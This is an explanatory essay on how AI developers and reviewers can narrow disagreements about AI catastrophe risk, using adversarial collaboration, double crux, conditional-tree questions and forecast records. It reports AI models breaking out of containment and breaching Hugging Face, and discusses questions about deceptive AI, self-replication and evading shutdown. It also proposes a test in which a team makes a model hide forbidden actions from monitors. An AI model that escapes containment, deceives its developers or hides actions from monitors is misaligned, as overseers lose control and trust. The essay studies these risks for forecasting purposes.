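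Eleven people per side is too few to separate the effects of profession, personality and opinion. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters and none of the concerned group came from the tournament's pool of skeptics, so some of the apparent disagreement about AI may reflect the kinds of people in each group. The researchers noticed that skeptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines. People within each group also disagreed with one another, and even those with similar overall estimates differed on which events would be bad news.

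Open Philanthropy's role is a more awkward problem. It paid for the study, and its staff recommended or approved the experts in the concerned group. It also provided one of the speakers for the skeptics, and a panel that includes its researchers would decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. This doesn't mean that anyone influenced the forecasts, but many of the concerned participants probably had colleagues, reading and ideas in common, so 11 similar estimates from them are weaker evidence than 11 from people who had never met. Researchers who came to worry about AI through cybersecurity or nuclear policy, for instance, might have argued differently and persuaded more skeptics.

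The study is therefore poor evidence about how dangerous AI is, but better evidence about persuasion. Participants had plenty of time, good moderators and a reasonable grasp of the other side's case, yet they changed their estimates very little, so a few more meetings probably would not have brought the groups together.

### Cheaper ways to compare two views

If the median participant's hours were typical, the 22 participants spent about 1,200 hours on the project in total, excluding the moderators' time. Most developers and reviewers will want a method that takes less time.

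They could write a joint statement of where they agree and where they still disagree. This takes a few days, and agreeing on the wording often reveals that they meant different things by the same term. But a statement without numbers can make them seem closer than they are. The invented developer and reviewer could both sign "safeguards may fail against a highly capable system", although the developer thinks this 10% likely and the reviewer 50%. A joint statement also usually leaves out what would change their minds.

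They could also exchange open letters, as when Hickman answered Narayanan and Kapoor on whether risk estimates are useful. Each writer can give a full argument in their own words without coordinating with the other, and readers can check whether the reply deals with it. But each writer chooses which points to answer and has an audience to impress, so the central disagreement can go unaddressed through several rounds. One researcher surveyed by Isch and colleagues joined an adversarial collaboration because a colleague suggested it instead of publishing a critical comment on their paper.

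The easiest option is to analyze what the parties have already said, without involving them. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to map the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, from its first episode in 2018 to March 2026. Two models independently broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third combined the results. The models labelled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgment. They also added premises the guest had left unspoken.

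The models then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. In 82% of these pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. For each contradiction, the models looked for the "root" disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
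|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements are about what will happen or what causes what, and a few are about definitions. Current facts made up the largest share of the guests' premises, but a much smaller share of their disagreements.

The models' map of the disagreement between the AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, shows that both regard extinction as unacceptable. It traces four smaller disagreements to a root disagreement about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. They also disagree about whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain a dangerous one so that people could recover from a failure. A reviewer could use this map as a first list of candidate cruxes without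 arranging a meeting.

Koçak and colleagues claim that their method gives a bystander much of the map that an adversarial collaboration produces. This is partly right, because the podcast map has many of the same topics, such as control, gradual progress and society's ability to respond. But it has no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether two speakers disagree slightly or by a factor of a thousand, or whether the answer to a question would change either speaker's view. Its five kinds of premise also have no natural place for a disagreement about how much to trust long arguments, which seemed so important in the 2023 study. Koçak and colleagues also claim that both approaches show the dispute to be about causes and forecasts rather than morals. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because the 2023 study asked how *likely* a catastrophe was, which leaves little room for moral disagreement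 to appear.

Mistakes are hard to spot, too. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which is reassuring about the extraction, but the check didn't test whether the models picked the right root disagreements. About three-quarters of the conclusions in the collection rested on at least one unspoken premise that the models had supplied. Speakers in a live discussion could reject a premise they don't hold, but they can't do that when models work from a transcript.

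The developer and the reviewer could avoid this by having a language model draft a map from the developer's safety reports and the reviewer's published criticism, after which each party would correct its own half. Mellers and colleagues used language models in roughly this way, and the opposing researchers took over once the models had produced a draft. They didn't compare this with a traditional adversarial collaboration, so nobody knows how much time the approach saves or whether people accept a model's summary more readily than an opponent's.

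### A protocol for the developer and the reviewer

A company and an outside reviewer can run a smaller version of the 2023 study over about three months, and can fix some of its weaknesses.

1. **They choose a moderator whom both accept.** Neither party should be able to dismiss the moderator alone. If the developer is paying, it should pay the whole fee at the start.
2. **Each side picks two or three people to speak for it.** They should all have the same number of paid hours. At least one person from the developer should know its safety tests in detail.
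3. **They agree on the terms in writing.** These include the exact question, the deadline, who may see confidential material and what they will publish. The developer may redact secrets but may not block the final report.
4. **Everyone privately sends the moderator an estimate, split into the same steps.** The moderator reveals the numbers all at once. Collecting them from individuals shows whether the people on one side actually agree with each other.
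5. **Each side writes one page setting out the other's case.** The other side corrects it until it would be willing to sign it. Nobody argues against a position before finishing this step.
6. **They look for cruxes and write down how each answer would change their estimates.** At least one crux should be something they can test within weeks.
7. **They run that test.** Both sides approve the design, and decide what counts as a pass, before it begins.
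8. **Everyone sends in a new private estimate, with a reason for any change.** The moderator records whether the reason was an argument, the test, newly disclosed evidence or outside news.
9. **They publish one report.** It has both sets of estimates, the reasons for the changes, the remaining disagreements and a date for the next meeting.

The test in step 7 is the main difference from the 2023 study, whose questions were nearly all about events still years away. Most of the gap between the invented developer and reviewer comes from their disagreement over whether safeguards would fail, and they can get some evidence about that quickly. For example, they could give an outside team ten working days to make the developer's best model carry out a forbidden task without the staff noticing.

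The developer thinks the team has a 30% chance of success. The developer will raise its estimate of safeguard failure from 10% to 24% if the team succeeds, and lower it to 4% if the team fails. The reviewer thinks the team has an 80% chance of success, and would raise its estimate of safeguard failure from 50% to 55% after a success or lower it to 30% after a failure. If their estimates for the other steps stay the same, a success would put the overall estimates at about 1% for the developer and 9.9% for the reviewer. A failure would put them at 0.16% and 5.4%.

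Writing this down beforehand makes it harder for either party to explain away an unwelcome result. If the team fails, both parties' estimates will fall, but the ratio of the reviewer's estimate to the developer's will rise from 22.5 to about 34. Parties who hadn't worked this out beforehand might take the higher ratio as a sign that somebody had ignored the evidence.

If the parties have only two days, they should keep the private estimates, the exchange of summaries and at least one test agreed in advance, even if someone else has to run it later. They can shorten the general debate, since eight weeks of it in 2023 did little to bring the forecasters' estimates closer.

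## Turning a disagreement into questions that events can settle

The developer's doubt that alignment is "that hard" may be a large part of the reason for their 0.4% estimate, but no event will settle it because it doesn't specify how hard "that hard" is, when anyone would know, or who would decide. The developer and the reviewer need a closely related claim that will have a clear answer by a certain date.

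### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method called double crux. Two people who disagree about a claim, A, look for a second claim, B, that they also disagree about and that could change either person's mind about A. The person who believes A would give it up if they learned that B is false, and the person who rejects A would accept it if they learned that B is true.

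CFAR's example is whether middle school students should wear uniforms. One person supports uniforms because they think uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. The other thinks uniforms don't do this, but would support them if they did. They still disagree about uniforms, but they now agree about what evidence would settle the question. If the claim about clothes is too vague to check, they can look for another claim that would settle it, and continue until they reach something they can research or test.

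The two people who disagree first define their terms and choose a specific case, which resolves some disagreements. Each then lists what would change their own mind, before hearing the other's list. When they find a claim that both lists share, each imagines learning that it is true, then that it is false, and checks whether they really would change their mind. Someone who can't say why they believe something can try predicting what will happen if they are right.

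CFAR calls the search for cruxes the weakest part of its method, and it reports no trial of double crux. It also acknowledges that people may have no single crux, for example if they have eight reasons and any five would be enough to support their belief. Estimates of AI risk seem likely to be like this because they depend on several steps. The reviewer also can't "give up" a 9% probability the way she could give up a belief about uniforms, so she and the developer only need to find a claim that would change both their estimates substantially.

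### From a doubt to a dated question

Suppose the invented developer and reviewer each list what would change their minds about alignment. The developer would worry more if

- making a model safe began to take up most of the cost of building it
- a new model could hide forbidden actions from monitors that had caught the previous one
- outsiders found a hidden goal that the company's tests had missed.

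The reviewer would worry less if

- researchers learned to read a model's goals from its internal workings
- monitors that worked on one model kept working on much more capable ones
- outside teams searched several generations of models for hidden goals and found none.

The second item on each list is about the same thing, so it is a good candidate for a double crux. The two sides can write it as a question: "By December 31, 2028, will the outside team report that the developer's monitors missed at least 10% of forbidden actions by its most capable model?"

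They then write the resolution rules. Both parties choose the team, which gives the model 500 forbidden tasks and tells it to hide what it is doing. An action counts as missed if the monitors raise no alert within an hour. The team first runs the same test on the developer's best model of January 2027. The question is void if the monitors already miss 10% of that model's actions, or if the developer releases no stronger model by the deadline. If the parties disagree about the result, their moderator decides.

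The question is much narrower than the original doubt, since a model that hides its actions on request may behave differently from one that has its own reasons to hide them. The developer should therefore imagine that the answer is yes. If the developer would respond "we'd just build better monitors", the question isn't a crux for the developer, and they should go back to their lists.

### Conditional-tree interviews

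*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a more systematic way to find such questions. A conditional tree starts with a person's estimate for the ultimate question and branches at each indicator event, depending on whether it happens. Each branch ends with the estimate the person would then have.

From May 2022 to October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviews had these steps:

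1. The interviewer explained conditional trees, which took about ten minutes, and offered $1,000 for any question that ended up among the most valuable.
2. The interviewee estimated the ultimate question, the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Extinction meant a population below 5,000.
3. The interviewee suggested events that would change this estimate a lot. An event had to be at least 10% likely in the interviewee's view.
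4. They chose one event, made it more specific, and the interviewee estimated the probability of extinction if it happened.
5. They repeated this for later dates, usually looking for stronger and stronger signs of danger. The dates were originally 2030, 2050 and 2070, but people who expected rapid progress needed earlier ones, so the interviewers let them choose.

The 10% rule excludes events that would be decisive but will almost certainly never happen. However, the 10% could be conditional on earlier events in the tree, so a sequence of three events that each meet the rule might have only a one in a thousand chance.

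A separate team wrote the final questions, so the interviewees didn't have to. The team drafted several versions of each one and considered how well they captured the original idea, how they might resolve yes or no for the wrong reason, whether anyone could resolve them, and how much work they would be for forecasters. It also adjusted thresholds that made a yes or a no almost certain. This produced 75 questions, a few of which the team never finished writing.

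To build a complete tree, the researchers asked superforecasters about every combination of four questions. The seven who replied put the chance of extinction at 0.94% on average. That estimate would rise to 6.21% if experts concluded that extinction-level viruses were feasible and AI also unintentionally killed more than a million people without an adequate response. They gave this combination a 2.8% chance. If neither happened, their estimate would fall by about half.

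### Two of the questions

Of the questions resolving by 2030, both superforecasters and concerned experts found "Administrative disempowerment warning shot" the most informative. It resolves yes if at least one of these things happens by 2030:

- In a single year, AI systems operating within a country keep at least 1% of its population from a significant part of their financial assets for a year or more, or keep domestic organizations and people from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long.
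- In a liberal democracy, AI systems prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, either by stopping them from voting or by throwing out their votes.
- In a single year, AI systems restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for at least three months, through travel bans or by revoking documents such as passports.
- In a single year, AI systems restrict more than 10% of a country's population from using the internet, or legal parts or functions of it, for at least three months.
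- AI systems legally restrict more than 5% of a country's citizens from certain kinds or areas of housing or employment for at least a year.

"Deceptive behavior warning shot" also has several routes to a yes by 2030:

- An AI system built or deployed by one of the top three AI labs does something its designers didn't intend. The company, a government or an independent regulator investigates, and reports that the system deceived, or may have deceived, its developers or deployers. Passive concealment counts.
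- A system from one of these labs does something unintended that causes at least $10,000 of damage, and a panel of experts concludes that it was hiding its plan from people or deceiving them about it.
- A top lab publicly reports that one of its state-of-the-art systems behaved deceptively, intentionally misrepresented its goals, or did something equivalent.

On average, the experts thought the second question 66% likely to resolve yes, and the superforecasters 32%.

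### How informative the questions were

McCaslin and colleagues had eight superforecasters rate the questions. All eight had taken part in the 2023 adversarial collaboration and put the risk of extinction below 1%. They first spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick answers, along with ratings from colleagues who knew the experts' views, to shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. The researchers measured how informative a question was by how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction its answer would be expected to remove.

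The comparison set was ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions that the superforecasters fully rated were more informative than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10).

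These results are encouraging, but the comparison favored the interview questions. The superforecasters' own quick ratings helped decide which of these reached the final round, while the platform questions were chosen mainly because many people had answered them. The researchers also included two interview questions picked at random from those with poor quick ratings. These would have removed 0.02% and 0.26% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. So at least some of the advantage probably comes from discarding weak questions, which anyone can do without interviewing experts.

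A few strong opinions also had a large influence. The question about administrative disempowerment scored 3.55%, mainly because one superforecaster would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it resolved yes. This person gave a yes only a 0.5% chance, although the interviewers required at least 10%. Three of the others wouldn't change their estimates, and one would lower theirs. The differences between individual questions were not statistically significant in either group.

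The headline result also covers only skeptics. Eleven concerned experts rated some of the questions too, with four to six of them answering each one, but only two of those questions came from the platforms. One of the two, on whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040, scored 4.19% among the experts, higher than most of the interview questions, but only 0.14% among the superforecasters. The experts also found questions about alignment more informative, while the superforecasters preferred questions about actual harm. A developer and a reviewer who want to narrow their disagreement should therefore both rate every question.

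McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes a lot of work and recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future. They also know of little evidence that people make accurate conditional forecasts, and their participants often gave incoherent answers at first.

### Faults of wording

A question can resolve yes even if the event that worried people never happens. The deception question came from an expert who imagined an AI system doing something bad after its release and an investigation showing that it wasn't a mistake. But a lab could satisfy the question's third condition with one sentence in a safety report about a test in which nobody was harmed. Similarly, the question about administrative disempowerment could resolve yes if a country used AI to check ages and keep children off social media, since children can easily make up a tenth of the population.

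Each party can check a question for loopholes by writing two short news stories: one in which the question resolves yes but their estimate of catastrophe stays the same, and one in which it resolves no even though the thing they feared has happened. If either story is plausible, they should change the wording. If the question could resolve yes in several ways that would affect them differently, they should give a separate estimate for each.

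Wording a question can also lose part of the original idea. The expert behind the administrative question imagined both AI denying many people control of their own lives and an inadequate response, such as a clumsy workaround. The final question doesn't mention the response, so one forecaster might assume governments would fix the problem within months while another assumes they would do nothing.

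Two sides can also imagine different events when a question combines two uncertainties. "No aligned AGI" resolves yes if, by 2070, no AI system both has AGI-like abilities and passes several checks of its alignment. That would happen if every AGI were misaligned, but also if nobody had built AGI. A yes would multiply the experts' estimates of extinction by 1.5 on average and the superforecasters' by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took a yes as a sign that there was no AGI at all. A better version would ask separately whether AGI will exist by 2070 and, if so, whether any of it will pass the checks.

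A question may also depend on the judgment of people whom only one side trusts. Three of the interview questions work like this:

- Whether advanced planning AI exists depends on whether Joseph Carlsmith says he is at least 90% confident that a system fits his own definition. If he isn't available, researchers who worked at Open Philanthropy in 2022 nominate a panel.
- One way to establish great progress in interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, is for the researcher Chris Olah, or a panel he nominates, to say that it happened.
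- Whether alignment research has made little progress depends partly on a survey of the leaders of alignment organizations, who would say how much their organizations' work had reduced the risk.

A skeptic can forecast what Carlsmith will say without caring about his answer, just as most skeptics in the 2023 study wouldn't have changed their minds because alignment researchers did. For a disagreement to narrow, both sides have to accept whoever judges the outcome. The developer and the reviewer could each nominate two panel members, who would choose a fifth. They could also use a measurement that doesn't require a panel, but they would still have to agree on who makes it. For example, the question about whether revenue from deep learning doubles every two years resolves yes if any one of four market research firms reports that it does, so the firm with the highest growth estimate determines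 the answer.

### Two ways to read a conditional

Suppose the developer asks the reviewer, "What would your estimate be if Congress passed a strict AI law by the end of 2028?" The reviewer might imagine *learning* that the law had passed and consider what she could infer about the world from that. Her answer would then be the ordinary conditional probability, P(U|C). Or she might imagine someone *imposing* the law while everything else stayed the same, and consider the law's effects. Statisticians write that probability as P(U|do(C)).

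The answers can point in opposite directions. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 40% chance that advanced AI will be hard to control. She gives the law a 60% chance of passing if AI is hard to control, because serious incidents would probably alarm Congress, and a 10% chance if it isn't. She puts the risk of catastrophe without the law at 30% if AI is hard to control and 1% if it isn't, and thinks the law would halve the risk in both cases. These beliefs imply her usual overall estimate of about 9%.

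If she learns that the law has passed, her probability that AI is hard to control rises from 40% to 0.24/0.30, or 80%. Her estimate of catastrophe becomes 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 0.5%, or about 12%. If someone imposed the law regardless of the incidents, that probability would stay at 40%, and her estimate of catastrophe would be 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 0.5%, or about 6%.

| | Law | No law |
|---|---|---|
| She learns what Congress did | 12.1% | 7.6% |
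| Someone imposes the outcome | 6.3% | 12.6% |

News of the law would make her more worried, even though she thinks the law would halve the risk. If the developer had the same beliefs but interpreted the question the other way, they would seem to disagree by a factor of two.

The same ambiguity affects the 2024 study, whose interviewers didn't ask whether people were thinking about causes. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a warning shot as without one. The commenter agreed that a warning would suggest that AI was dangerous, but pointed out that it might also persuade governments to act. An expert who considered only the first effect would give a higher estimate than one who considered both.

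The first reading is the right one for a crux, because the parties want to know how they will react to the news. They can ask, "If you learned on January 1, 2029 that the law had passed, what would your estimate be, considering both why it passed and what it will do?" Someone deciding whether to support the law should use the second reading.

The parties can also make the question depend on how the world responds to the event. The interview question about AI causing more than a million deaths resolves yes only if an expert panel also believes that the world's response hasn't noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. This condition removes much of the ambiguity. The superforecasters found this question the most informative, although much of its score comes from one person's strong opinion.

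### AI forecasters and conditional questions

Rating 75 questions would take much less work if AI could make the forecasts, which is becoming realistic for ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported results from the institute's ongoing test of forecasts about real events. The best systems' scores were consistent with parity but didn't show that AI was better, and they could still change as more questions resolve. Several earlier claims of parity relied on questions that had already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026* treats such tests as unreliable because the answers can leak into them.

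Conditional questions seem to be harder for AI systems. In 2026, after talking to people at FRI, Scott Alexander reported on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the institute had tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, as if they hadn't fully understood what a conditional was. The people he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. They were working on a new test, with results due in a few months. The account is second-hand and gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the weakness was or how much of it remains.

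*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger 2026), a benchmark from FRI, covers part of the problem using Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilizations compete. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts what will happen later. The researchers can then copy the saved game, change one thing, such as a civilization's form of government, and play on. This lets them score forecasts of P(Y|do(X)), the probability of Y if someone intervenes to make X happen. Such forecasts normally can't be scored in the real world because history happens only once.

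In two pilots, one with a change of government and one with a gift of 500 gold, all nine models forecast the altered game better on average when they knew about the change. In a separate check on Claude Opus 4.5, adding an empty condition barely changed the error (from 0.169 to 0.165, where lower is better), while adding the real change of government raised it to 0.360. The model was evidently responding to the condition's content, but the check doesn't show that it responded well. Lee and colleagues call this part of the benchmark a demonstration and haven't yet released the part that tests P(Y|X), the kind of forecast that crux questions need.

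The same FRI researchers, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), also report in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models make worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and might suddenly break from their trend. AI revenue and computing power could easily behave like this, so the problem may affect many questions about AI.

For now, the developer and the reviewer could use AI to draft questions, look for loopholes and estimate how likely each event is. But each still has to say how an answer would change their own estimate, since even a perfect forecast of events wouldn't show what would persuade the reviewer. They also shouldn't ask a model to answer on the other party's behalf. According to the FRI researchers who spoke to Astral Codex Ten, a model told to assume that AI will advance rapidly gives higher numbers on every AI question without working out what that view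 implies.

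## Checking the cruxes as events resolve them

After the developer and the reviewer write their questions, they have to wait for the answers. An answer is most likely to narrow their disagreement if they expected different answers, if it arrives before they have to act, and if both wrote down in advance how they would respond to it.

### When an answer can help

In the ten-day test of the developer's safeguards, the developer gives the outside team a 30% chance of success and the reviewer gives it 80%. A success is therefore about 2.7 times as likely on the reviewer's view as on the developer's. After a success, an observer who began by trusting both views equally should put 73% on the reviewer's view. After a failure, the observer should put 78% on the developer's. If both parties had said 80%, neither result would give the observer a reason to prefer one view over the other.

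The answer also has to come before the decision it is meant to inform. For the concerned group in the 2023 study, the most informative question was whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in a single year. That question stays open until 2070, too late to help a developer who has to decide about a release next spring.

Even a timely answer will usually leave a low estimate low. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, a skeptic at 0.1% can't consistently assign more than a 10% chance to moving above 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%. By the same reasoning, the developer at 0.4% can assign at most a 4.4% chance to ever reaching the reviewer's 9%. So an estimate that barely moves for several years doesn't show that the developer is stubborn.

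### Keeping a record

For each question, the parties should save the exact wording, the deadline, the name of the judge and their own forecasts. For the invented question about whether AI gives untrained people substantial help in making a virus, the entry might look like this:

| | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe today | 0.4% | 9% |
| Chance of a yes | 6% | 57% |
| Estimate after a yes | 2% | 12% |
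| Estimate after a no | 0.3% | 5% |
| The kind of yes they imagine | Help with one difficult step | Help with most of the work |
| Estimate a week after the answer | | |

The fifth row is there because people with different expectations imagine different events. Someone who thinks AI is safe may assume a yes would be a technicality, while someone who is worried pictures a disaster. They might record very different updates even though they would react the same way to the same event.

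The moderator keeps a copy, and nobody edits an entry after the parties have signed it. If the parties change their minds before the answer is known, they can add dated notes.

Suppose the trial finds that AI does help, but the developer's estimate rises only to 0.5% instead of 2%. A new fact about the trial may justify this, such as learning that the volunteers had biology degrees. But if the developer explains that laboratory trials are never very informative, it could have said so before the trial, and its entry should have shown nearly the same estimate for either result. The reviewer can also ask whether the developer would have offered this reason if the trial had found that AI doesn't help. If trials are uninformative, that result shouldn't have lowered the estimate to 0.3% either.

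James, one of the skeptics, set a good example by saying in advance how a finding would affect his views. He wrote in 2023 that he wouldn't be much more worried if evaluators found that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. His reasons included that the abilities might be very weak and that the finding would probably lead people to work harder on alignment. If evaluators do find these abilities and James stays calm, nobody can accuse him of inventing those reasons afterwards.

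A difference from the recorded figure isn't always a sign of bad faith, because people often don't know how they would react. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants twice about "escalating warning shots", in which AI causes one deadly or costly event and then, within three years, another about ten times as large. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe if these events happened was 37%. After about an hour, it was 17%, so the warning shots had gone from raising the group's estimate to lowering it. Individual answers after the longer period ranged from 6% to 90%.

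The developer and the reviewer should therefore estimate each update twice, on different days. If the reviewer says 12% on Monday and 15% on Friday, she doesn't need to explain why she ended up at 14%.

### Five of the 2023 questions

Almost all of the 2023 crux questions run until 2030. The table shows the median forecasts for five of them. The last two columns give each group's estimated probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, first if the question resolves yes, then if it resolves no.

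| Question | Concerned: chance of yes | Skeptical: chance of yes | Concerned: catastrophe after yes / no | Skeptical: catastrophe after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find autonomous replication | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| A developer disables a power-seeking AI | 30% | 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
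| The US requires testing before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |

The researchers used participants' other answers to calculate the estimates that apply if a crux resolves "no". Each number is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may come from different people.

The replication question resolves yes if METR, or a project with similar aims, concludes that state-of-the-art models can "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources" and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'". The evidence must come from real-world conditions or tests that closely resemble them.

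The most relevant incident came in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, as Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported. This incident and the similar break-ins that Anthropic disclosed are evidence that AI systems can get past limits their developers meant to enforce. But breaking into a computer system doesn't show that a model can copy itself or keep running while people try to switch it off. The incident alone doesn't meet the wording, which also requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities.

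The July incident comes closer to meeting the wording of the shutdown question, which resolves yes if developers try to "disable or destroy an AI system of their own creation" that cost at least $10 million, after it has shown power-seeking behavior. Qualifying behaviors include autonomous hacking and attempts to get around the developers' controls, and the incident seems to fit both. People could still argue about whether a model under test was acting autonomously.

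The second half of the wording is harder to apply. A developer might stop the agents involved, pause training or postpone a release, and it is unclear which of these would count as trying to disable the system. The question doesn't specify how long the system would have to stay off or who would decide. Participants spent only about ten minutes on it, so their answers don't show what they had in mind. For now it is best to treat the question as open.

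The mathematics question resolves yes if AI is responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. AI counts as "responsible" if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judges that somebody found the "key pieces of a solution" by prompting an AI system. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, both human and AI, gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. It lists this among the cases where they underestimated AI, which implies that AI has since solved one. The Next Web reports that OpenAI made a claim in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of these problems. This question is open too, because neither OpenAI's claim nor Astral Codex Ten's remark is a decision by the panel.

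A decision by the panel that AI had solved one of the problems would be historic, but it would do almost nothing to settle the dispute about catastrophe. The skeptics' median estimate would be 0.12% after a yes and 0.1% after a no, and the concerned group's would be slightly lower after a yes than after a no. The skeptics also thought a yes was twice as likely as the concerned group did, so a yes would mean that the skeptics had made the better forecast about AI's abilities.

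The groups disagreed most about whether the US government would implement a regulation "requiring testing of AI systems before they are deployed". The concerned group's median forecast was 80% and the skeptics' was 10%. The answer will show which group understood American politics better, but it wouldn't change either group's median estimate of catastrophe. The question is therefore not a crux for either group, even though their forecasts are far apart.

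In June 2026, the US used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive doesn't meet the question's wording because it restricted who could use the models but didn't require anyone to test them. A voluntary agreement to test models wouldn't count either, since the question requires a regulation.

The Forecasting Research Institute had to make a similar decision about one of its own questions. Its 2026 panel had just given a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The institute decided that the June directive didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models. This is the right way to treat a near miss, though someone who forecast that governments would soon intervene may feel cheated. The forecasters answered the question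 as written, and they can still say that the directive changed their minds.

The superforecaster question can't resolve until 2030, when researchers would have to survey the 2022 tournament's participants again. It resolves yes if the median superforecaster then gives AI existential risk by 2100 a "5% or greater probability". Current estimates are well below that. In 2026 the median superforecaster gave a 2.4% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and extinction can't be more likely than that because it would also kill more than a tenth of humanity.

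The wording of this question also needs attention before 2030. One version in the 2023 report concerns "extinction" and another concerns "X-risk", which for many people includes a permanent loss of human control. A superforecaster might put the first at 1% and the second at 6%, so the choice of version could determine the answer.

### The 2026 incidents as evidence

The July incident seems relevant to three cruxes: whether AI can acquire resources, whether it seeks power and whether safeguards hold. But it shouldn't be counted as three separate pieces of evidence. If the reviewer tripled her odds of catastrophe once because of the incident, her estimate would rise from 9% to 23%. If she tripled them again for each of the other two cruxes, it would rise to 73%. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask anyone what they would think if several questions resolved yes together, so we can't infer from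 the 2023 forecasts how far such an incident should have moved the participants' estimates.

Both sides can also claim that the incident supports them. The concerned group can point out that containment failed at a leading AI company. The skeptics expected early trouble to make people more careful, so they can say that a serious warning came from a break-in rather than mass death. Neither side forecast this event in the 2023 study, and it is easy to interpret an event afterwards as fitting one's view.

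The developer and the reviewer will learn more if they make predictions about the next incident. Suppose the developer adopts stricter controls and gives a 15% chance of another break-in within a year, while the reviewer gives 60%. A break-in would be four times as likely on the reviewer's view as on the developer's, and a year without one would be about twice as likely on the developer's view. They could also predict whether the developer or an outsider would notice first, since the outcome would give them some evidence of how well the monitoring works.

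Forecasters should agree in advance on how much anyone will look for incidents. If a developer looks less carefully next year, it will find fewer break-ins even if its safeguards haven't improved.

### How well each side forecast AI progress

The 2022 tournament included short-term questions whose answers are now known. The median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

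In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute went back to the tournament's forecasts. It found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. But people who were more accurate on the short-term questions didn't have clearly higher or lower estimates of long-term risk.

More recent forecasts have been wrong in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to 18 months. Todd says he underestimated progress too, even though critics had accused him of believing company hype.

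These errors have at least two explanations. The first is that superforecasters usually start from how often something happened in the past and adjust a little for the present case. This works well for elections and wars, but it may fail for a technology that improves as quickly as AI. The second, which Astral Codex Ten also reports, is that the errors may all come from one mistake. If ten forecasts were independent and each had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten trillion. If they all depended on the same assumption about the speed of progress, that chance would be 5%.

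If the second explanation is right, a long list of missed benchmarks is much weaker evidence against superforecasters than it looks. It still counts against them, because they made the shared assumption.

The superforecasters could still be right about catastrophe. The skeptics and the concerned group already agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, and a skeptic can accept that progress is fast without expecting AI to kill everyone. In the invented example, if the developer became certain that a dangerously capable system will exist by 2040, its estimate of catastrophe would rise only from 0.4% to 0.5%.

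Fast progress could have a larger effect through the other steps. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters on the institute's 2026 panel agreed that fast progress would leave policy and society less time to adapt. The developer should therefore ask whether its estimate for the safeguards depended on having several years to improve them.

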